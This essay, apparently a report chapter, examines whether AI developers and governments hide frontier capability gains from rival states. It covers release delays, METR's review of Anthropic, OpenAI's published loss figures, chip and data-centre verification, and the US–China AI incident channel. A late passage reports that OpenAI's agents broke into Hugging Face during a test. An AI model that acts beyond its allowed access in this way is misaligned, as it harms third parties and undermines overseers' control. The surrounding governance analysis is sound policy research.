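The same delay before release also hides more progress when progress speeds up. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. At that pace, a four-month delay hides as much progress as a delay of nearly eight months would have before, or six to eleven months across METR's interval. A developer that keeps to its usual release schedule therefore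 hides more progress than it used to, even without intending to.

An outsider could still have estimated the acceleration fairly well. Anthropic had estimated it at 1.7 when it released a small model called Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. The difference is well within METR's margin of error. Both figures rely on an index of tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement in AI research as a whole.

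Companies have also restricted or cancelled releases openly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, its highest category of danger, and moved work on the model into more secure research environments. In September it released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI dropped plans to release Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests. A company that announces such a decision tells foreign governments that it has a model too dangerous to sell, which might alarm them more than an ordinary launch.

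### Mathematical results from unreleased models

A company can reveal what a hidden model can do by publishing the model's work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mills describes the version Alpöge used as an unreleased "research" model. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

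Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had run the check on his own computer and seen at least three other successful ones. These early checks make an error in the reasoning unlikely, but before accepting the proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and that the proof relies on no hidden assumption. Texas Public Radio's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement.

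In September OpenAI had claimed a solution to another of the institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians say that proof appears correct but have not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

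A foreign government can learn that these models exist and are very good at mathematics without having access to them. It learns less about their limits, which the companies may not know either. In August Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis. It did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge announced his proof about three months later. Anthropic may well have been candid in August but wrong. A rival can't easily tell an honest mistake from deliberate understatement, and after a few such mistakes it may stop believing a company's modest forecasts.

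The episode also suggests that such a result would be hard to keep quiet for long. Alpöge made his discovery late on a Sunday and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. He published on the Friday, the day after the company's shares began trading, and wrote that he "just could not live if I waited even longer". Keeping a discovery secret for months to avoid alarming a foreign government would require much more restraint from Anthropic's staff.

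### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo worried less about delays of a few months than about what would happen once a company had AGI, which he defines as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know about the latest systems. He also expected the leaders to try to prolong the secrecy while they used AGI to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

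Kokotajlo predicted that leaders would keep progress secret because they feared a public backlash and feared that competitors would race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut the project down, and they would want to keep their domestic and international enemies from finding out. This last motive is close to a fear of provoking a rival state, but he did not single out foreign attack, and he was predicting what leaders would think, not reporting what any of them had said. He also expected them to tell the White House, because a president who had not been told might close the project if an employee exposed it, while one who had been involved from the start would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor.

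Kokotajlo considers a secret project dangerous even if nobody attacks it. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and he thinks they would most likely trust it when they shouldn't. If they were right to trust it, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He once opposed openness because he thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now thinks they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI project through spying, whatever the American public knows. If he is right, secrecy wouldn't stop China from attacking, and China would learn little from openness. But he doesn't consider that, as with Israel's nuclear weapons, a public announcement could provoke a rival that already had the facts.

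He proposes that companies promise not to build AGI in secret. Once their systems passed agreed benchmarks, companies would publish their internal models' best scores. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, publish their arguments that the models were safe, and let employees criticise those arguments in public. The models would stay secure. A rival would then know how advanced the developer was but would find it no easier to copy the work, so it might come to fear a lead it could not close.

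### What the companies have volunteered

Kokotajlo's prediction that leaders would hide their use of AI to speed up research looked doubtful by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gave detailed figures on that use. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

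OpenAI warns that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these figures. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning, and the company's computing power had also grown.

Some of the detail would interest an intelligence analyst. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in certain training work fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. A reader can work out from these figures that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in that work. Fortune (2026) called the disclosure's picture of automation inside a leading company unusually granular.

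Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work Claude leads isn't necessarily its share of the progress.

Anthropic also let METR examine the company using unreleased models' scores, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

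This was a large change from what outsiders could have learned a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered little evidence either way, and it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do the research by itself. METR does not take payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers partly disagreed with each other about how to interpret Anthropic's data.

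Outsiders have to take METR's word for much of this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove anything from the published version of its report, which ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published version therefore shows how fast Anthropic is moving but leaves out much of what is driving its progress. This may be a bad combination for a rival that fears being left behind, because the rival learns that progress is rapid but doesn't learn enough to catch up or to judge how long the acceleration will last. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, it has more reason to expect both rapid change and a lasting lead.

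### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of progress that AI companies usually guard as a trade secret. A language model learns in its first stage of training, called pretraining, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is

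−ln p

and its log-perplexity is the average loss over a whole text. A lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki's figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code that the models had not seen in training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main ones. The third column of the table converts them into the probability that a model would have to give every correct token to get the same score, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

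| Stage | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | A run of answers to long-standing questions |
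| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

The changes in score look small beside the changes in ability, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to emerge between scores of 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also warns that AI could help set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

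Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on this measure and others, until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit might give Mutual Assured AI Malfunction the threshold it lacks, one that both sides could recognise before anyone resorted to sabotage. But a developer measures its own loss on its own computers, so a rival government would have to trust the figure or find a way to check it.

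Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes OpenAI's publication of the measure but objects that loss captures only pretraining and so misses at least half of what matters. OpenAI's chart shows little improvement in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A rival that watched only this measure would have missed most of that progress.

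Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare across companies. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The company also says nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

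At least one other company, Microsoft, responded by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reporting a score of 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, and Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. In the earlier Bayesian example, silence became suspicious once enough harmless developers had disclosed. Two companies are too few for that, but commentators already thought Anthropic should explain its silence.

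### The reasons companies give

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In September OpenAI had argued that the public needs to know how the most capable systems are progressing to have a say in their development. It hoped to encourage a norm of disclosure and said the law should require companies to publicly track their AI's progress towards improving itself.

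Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the METR review in similar terms. He wrote that most AI research happens inside the leading companies, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast the risks are growing.

The companies may also have had self-interested reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR carried out its review, and evidence of rapid progress can attract investors. OpenAI's proposed limits would bind its competitors too. Both companies disclosed that AI was accelerating their research, which is the news that a developer afraid of foreign attack would most want to suppress. They may not fear an attack, they may assume that China already knows, or they may think publicity is worth the risk.

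They give various reasons for what they withhold:

| What the company withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Size, hardware and training methods of GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Competition and safety |
| Most of the key evidence in METR's review (Anthropic, 2026) | Commercial sensitivity, and the risk of showing others how to go faster |
| Astra's successor (OpenAI, 2026) | Worse results in safety tests, according to press reports |
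| Some details of research acceleration (OpenAI, 2026) | Security and proprietary information |

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI refused to disclose the model's size or how much computing power it had used, though the company was already measuring loss on its internal code. LifeArchitect's page *GPT 4* reproduces the refusal. McCandlish's explanation for the redactions, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), comes closest to addressing rivalry between states. He feared "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. But he was describing rivals who copy and race, and did not mention any who might attack.

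None of the reasons in the table is fear of provoking a rival state. This is only weak evidence that developers don't have that fear, because a company that hid a gain to avoid alarming China would defeat its purpose by saying so, and it could truthfully cite trade secrets or security instead. The table also contains only a handful of statements, all about two American companies. Still, competition and safety are enough to explain the secrecy on record without assuming another motive. An internal memo about how a foreign government might react to an announcement would be much better evidence, as would testimony from a former employee who took part in such a discussion.

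### Proposals for a secret national project

Governments have more reason than companies to think about foreign attack, and more power to keep secrets. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The core research team would then move into the kind of secure facility used for classified work. He wants secrecy mainly because he believes Chinese spies could otherwise steal the models and the methods behind them.

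Aschenbrenner considers the danger that China might try to sabotage the American project, but he doesn't propose hiding progress to prevent it. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, partly to avert a last desperate military attempt to stop the project. China would have to see how far behind it was, or it would have no reason to accept. The offer also faces the commitment problem, because China would have little assurance that the United States would keep its promises after winning.

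In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American consultancy Gladstone AI examined what a government project to build superintelligence would require. It found the leading AI companies and their data centres badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage. One attack it describes would cost tens of thousands of dollars and could disable a data centre worth billions for six months or more. If these findings are right, a government project that moved into existing buildings would not actually be secret.

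A national project would change how rivals interpret silence. When a company stops publishing, rivals can assume it is protecting its profits. That explanation would be hard to believe if a country's leading researchers all stopped publishing at about the same time, as American nuclear physicists did in 1940. A government could avoid this by letting companies keep publishing and selling ordinary models during the secret work, but both efforts would need many of the same researchers and much of the same computing power.

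The American and Chinese governments already use AI in classified or military work, some of it publicly acknowledged. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, available only to people who work in classified settings. A month later the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI has installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an open model from the American company Meta into a tool for military intelligence. Chinese military procurement notices have also mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

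These projects mostly adapt models that companies developed for civilian customers. They don't show whether either government is also building a more advanced model in secret. In November 2025 President Trump publicly launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. His executive order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but any classified programme would not be announced in a public order.

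Limits on foreign access can hide a model from one country while others use it freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Under their own policies, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms.

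Despite such limits, the Chinese government probably knows what a public model can do, because it can read foreign tests or use the model through an intermediary abroad. But the limits make its knowledge less direct, and they may lead it to suspect that the United States is keeping the best AI for itself, which supports the expectation that the American lead will last.

### What developers must report about internal use

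California has the most direct legal requirement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

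The summaries are confidential and cover risk rather than capability. A company doesn't have to report a model's scores or how far the model is ahead of the public version. If the company concluded that a powerful model posed little risk when used internally, its summary might reveal very little. Developers must publish a fuller report when they release a new frontier model, but not for a model they keep internal.

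California's law also lets developers black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company that feared alarming China could probably cite national security to remove evidence of its progress, though the state could later find out what it had removed.

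In the European Union, the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ computing operations in training, so the Commission can learn of a large model before its release. But the act's duties fall on companies that put models on the European market. It largely exempts research before release, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. An AI that speeds up a company's research might well fall outside the law, which is one of the ambiguities Kwon and Casper identified. The act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

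China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore use a powerful model internally without having to register it under those rules, although the Chinese government has many other ways to find out what a company is doing.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US Commerce Department when they were training very large AI models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration has since encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but it can change that policy at any time.

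All legally required reports on internal models go to the developer's own regulators or to European ones. Chinese officials have no right to see the reports on American companies' models, and American officials have no comparable right in China. Confidential reports can help a government restrain a company whose work might provoke a rival, but they can't reassure the rival unless its government can learn what they contain.

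## What a rival can detect, and what verification could add

Without access to those reports, a rival government has to find out for itself how far a developer has got. It can learn much more about the buildings where developers train models than about the models themselves.

### Buildings, power and chips

Developers train their most advanced models on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 115,000 American homes use on average. A site on that scale needs a substation, rows of cooling equipment and usually a year or more of construction, all visible to satellites. Even the quickest builders take months. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused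 factory in Memphis into a working data centre.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has shown how much outsiders can learn without secret sources. Its *Frontier Data Centers* database (2025) combines commercial satellite images with building permits and company statements. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so Epoch estimates how much power the chips in a building can use from how much heat the fans and chillers on and around it can remove. This assumes that Epoch has identified the equipment correctly and that the owner installed about as much cooling as the chips need. When the database opened in November 2025, Epoch estimated that it covered about 15 per cent of the computing power that AI chip companies had delivered worldwide. An intelligence agency has better satellites than Epoch, but it would learn less from public records in China than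 Epoch does from those in the United States.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists other sources that require little or no cooperation from the country being observed, including energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Someone with detailed data from the grid might be able to tell whether a site is training a model or answering customers' requests. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's electricity demand can swing by many megawatts within seconds. The data would still not show what the model had learned.

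Chip sales provide a separate check. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies buy most of them. A country that bought far more chips than its known data centres could hold would attract attention. Estimates are much less reliable where the trade is illegal. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

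Developers can also rent computing power abroad. A satellite may then show the building but not who is using it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the new rules work, Chinese developers will have to work more in China, on Chinese chips. American analysts could then learn more by counting Chinese data centres, but less from the sales records of American chip companies.

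Some advances don't need a large site. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 chips for about two months. Those chips would have needed only about three megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply. DeepSeek also used computing power on earlier experiments, and the leading models of 2026 need far more than V3 did. Still, V3 and its successor startled American investors, even though DeepSeek had published a detailed account of how it trained V3.

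### Methods and models

Better training methods let a developer get more out of the same chips. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A developer that kept a year's worth of such improvements secret could do as much with its chips as a competitor with 2.8 times as many (1.8 to 5.3 times across that interval), and overhead images of its data centres would not reveal the advantage.

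Even if a rival measured a site's computing power perfectly, it would not know whether the owner was using a quarter of it or all of it to train its best model, or whether the owner had no secret improvements or a year's worth. Across those possibilities, the strongest model would have about 11 times as much effective computing power behind it as the weakest, and a rival that assumes the worst will prepare for the strongest. A larger site could produce a more powerful model, so a developer that builds an enormous data centre and says nothing about its results gives a rival more to fear than an equally silent small developer. A rival that finds no large sites can take some comfort, because a country without them is unlikely to be training a model that depends on them.

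Outsiders learn about methods and internal models mainly from people. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a possible breakthrough in a project called Q*, which later reports linked to OpenAI's work on reasoning. The report gave outsiders a hint of the advance, though they couldn't judge its importance. Ten months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. DeepSeek published a model of similar ability, along with its method, four months after seeing that the approach worked.

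Spies may learn more than journalists do. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, which the public didn't learn until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. A Google engineer, convicted by a US jury in January 2026, began copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022, and Google didn't find out until late 2023. A developer may therefore believe it is hiding a gain that a rival has known about for a year.

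A rival's chance of discovering a secret depends heavily on how many people know it. If 300 people know about an internal model and each has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of revealing it to the rival, deliberately or not, the rival has a 45 per cent chance of finding out within a year. That is about 5 per cent a month, well above the monthly 2.2 per cent at which hiding stopped being safer in the earlier year-long comparison. If only 50 people knew, the rival's chance would be about 10 per cent a year, and hiding would be safer on the same assumptions.

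American analysts have had fairly good information about Chinese models because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. That may be changing. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, reports that China's internet regulator and its economic planning agency have sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Two Chinese ministries have also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say that they want to stop AI from spreading improperly or escaping control, and that normal international exchanges could continue. Even so, these measures would probably leave foreigners with less information about Chinese models.

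No state is publicly known to have caught another hiding an AI data centre, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a detection rate. The table gives rough judgements for the United States and China, based on the evidence above and assuming that each is searching hard for the other's hidden sites.

| What a developer might hide | Main signs | How long it might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
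| A new data centre of 100 megawatts or more | Construction, cooling equipment, power supply, chip orders | Weeks or months, probably not until it opens |
| A much smaller site | Chip orders, staff | Possibly years |
| What a known site is being used for | Staff, contracts, electricity use, espionage | Months |
| A better training method | Leaks, staff who change jobs, espionage, the rival's own research | Several months to two years |
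| The abilities of an internal model | Leaks, espionage, results published with its help | Months, but perhaps only days if the rival has a well-placed spy |

A rival can thus usually see how much computing power a developer has, but not how well the developer is using it. This is awkward for a developer that fears attack, because the rival knows where to strike but must guess whether it has a reason to.

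### Why inspection can make a state less safe

If a rival's guesses about a developer's AI progress are dangerous, the developer could let the rival check that progress. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom allow such checks on their arms. Arms are expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree to have fewer. But each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure it is complying, and what it sees may also help it attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can reassure one side without endangering the other.

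Two sides may be unable to agree on inspections even when both want a deal. Suppose that inspections reassure a rival only if they would catch at least 40 per cent of violations, and that a developer will accept them only if they raise a saboteur's chance of success by no more than 10 percentage points. If each 10-point increase in the detection rate adds 2 points to the saboteur's chance, the two sides can agree on any rate from 40 to 50 per cent. If it adds 4 points, the developer will accept a rate of no more than 25 per cent, which is too low to reassure the rival.

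Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors searching for hidden weapons had to investigate the organisations that also protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq's leaders therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not they had weapons to hide. Khrushchev similarly worried that the United States would use Open Skies flights for spying.

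States have sometimes avoided the problem by limiting only what they could count from a distance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries then added thousands. An agreement that limited data centres but not what developers did inside them would leave a similar gap.

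Confirming where the largest AI data centres are would reveal little, because both sides can already find them. Access to the work inside is much more sensitive. Unlike a missile, a large model's weights could be carried out on a few portable drives, and an inspector might remember the main idea behind a training method. Inspectors would also see how the developer protects its systems, which a saboteur would need to know. The risk of inspections revealing too much is the problem behind Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control.

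### When good security blinds a rival

A developer can hide its progress from rivals without meaning to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a scenario much like MAIM. They note that it largely requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and interfere with it. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

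It would be hard to keep security within those limits, because a company can't sensibly leave a gap for Chinese intelligence and count on criminals not to find it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND report, describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. A developer that reached that level would protect its models from theft, which most people would consider responsible, but would also shut out the spies MAIM relies on until states agree to inspections.

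Better security that hides a project from a rival could make an attack more or less likely. If the rival's spies had been reporting that the project was less advanced than people feared, the rival would lose that reassurance. If they had been about to discover an alarming gain, better security might prevent an attack. And if the rival knew that the developer was about to improve its defences, it might sabotage the project while its hackers could still get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and they consider every other course they examine unacceptably dangerous.

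### Hardware guarantees and limited inspections

Researchers have proposed checks that would answer a narrow question without revealing much else. As a Cold War precedent, a 1987 treaty let American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk X-ray part of a missile inside its container to tell whether it was a permitted or a banned type.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies a similar idea to training. Each AI chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would then read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that the declared runs could have produced them. Without handing its models to the inspectors' government, the developer could show that it had declared its large training runs.

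Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would have an additional processor that could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. The processor could also enforce an agreement by blocking prohibited work.

Tracking AI chips might help a developer prove that it isn't hiding a better model. If governments registered all large stocks of AI chips, and each chip kept a verifiable record of its use, a developer could show that it had not carried out a training run above a certain size. This wouldn't reveal how good its methods were. To measure that, the hardware would have to run tests on the developer's models and report only the scores, and the two governments would have to agree on which tests matter.

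Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, so China would hardly trust an American security chip. The two countries could design one together and justify each choice to the other. Or each could supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think such duplication might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent, which they consider bearable.

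An international body would then have to oversee production, keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, and test finished devices. Testing a random sample of one in every thousand devices would give it a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a chance of over 99 per cent if there were 5,000. National intelligence agencies would continue to look for violations. Small amounts of computing power would probably remain outside the system, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would matter for the most powerful models.

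None of this is ready for use between rivals. The technology was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie described it in 2025. They thought a basic version could expand relatively quickly once governments wanted it, but that commercial security features would often not be good enough for international verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but that some of the technology had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

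The methods that depend on people need the least new technology. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can judge a company's rate of progress within weeks, but Anthropic had chosen to let METR in. It would be much harder for an American or Chinese company to admit reviewers whom the other country trusted.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have started by discussing a far more modest step than inspections. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where the American side proposed a system for sharing information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent said that the two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026).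 The next day, he said he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers, as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports.

After President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

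In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. EconoTimes reports that either government could use the planned channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

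Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

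Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

Neither government has announced a duty to give notice of capability gains. The channel is for incidents, so a developer could finish a model far stronger than anything its rival had and use it internally for months, and if nothing went wrong, its government would have nothing to report through the channel. The planned exchange on testing comes closer to such notice, but it covers each side's testing methods, not the results.

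Incident reports could still reveal capabilities indirectly. Bessent has cited the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, during a test. A useful warning about such an incident would have to describe what the agents could do, so China would learn something about OpenAI's unreleased models. A government that wanted to hide a gain would have a reason to delay the warning or leave out the details.

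The channel might also prevent an attack made by mistake. If rogue AI agents damaged a Chinese data centre, an early American warning could keep China from treating the damage as deliberate sabotage. But China would have to believe the warning, and a country that had sabotaged the site might give the same warning.

### What the governments would need to know first

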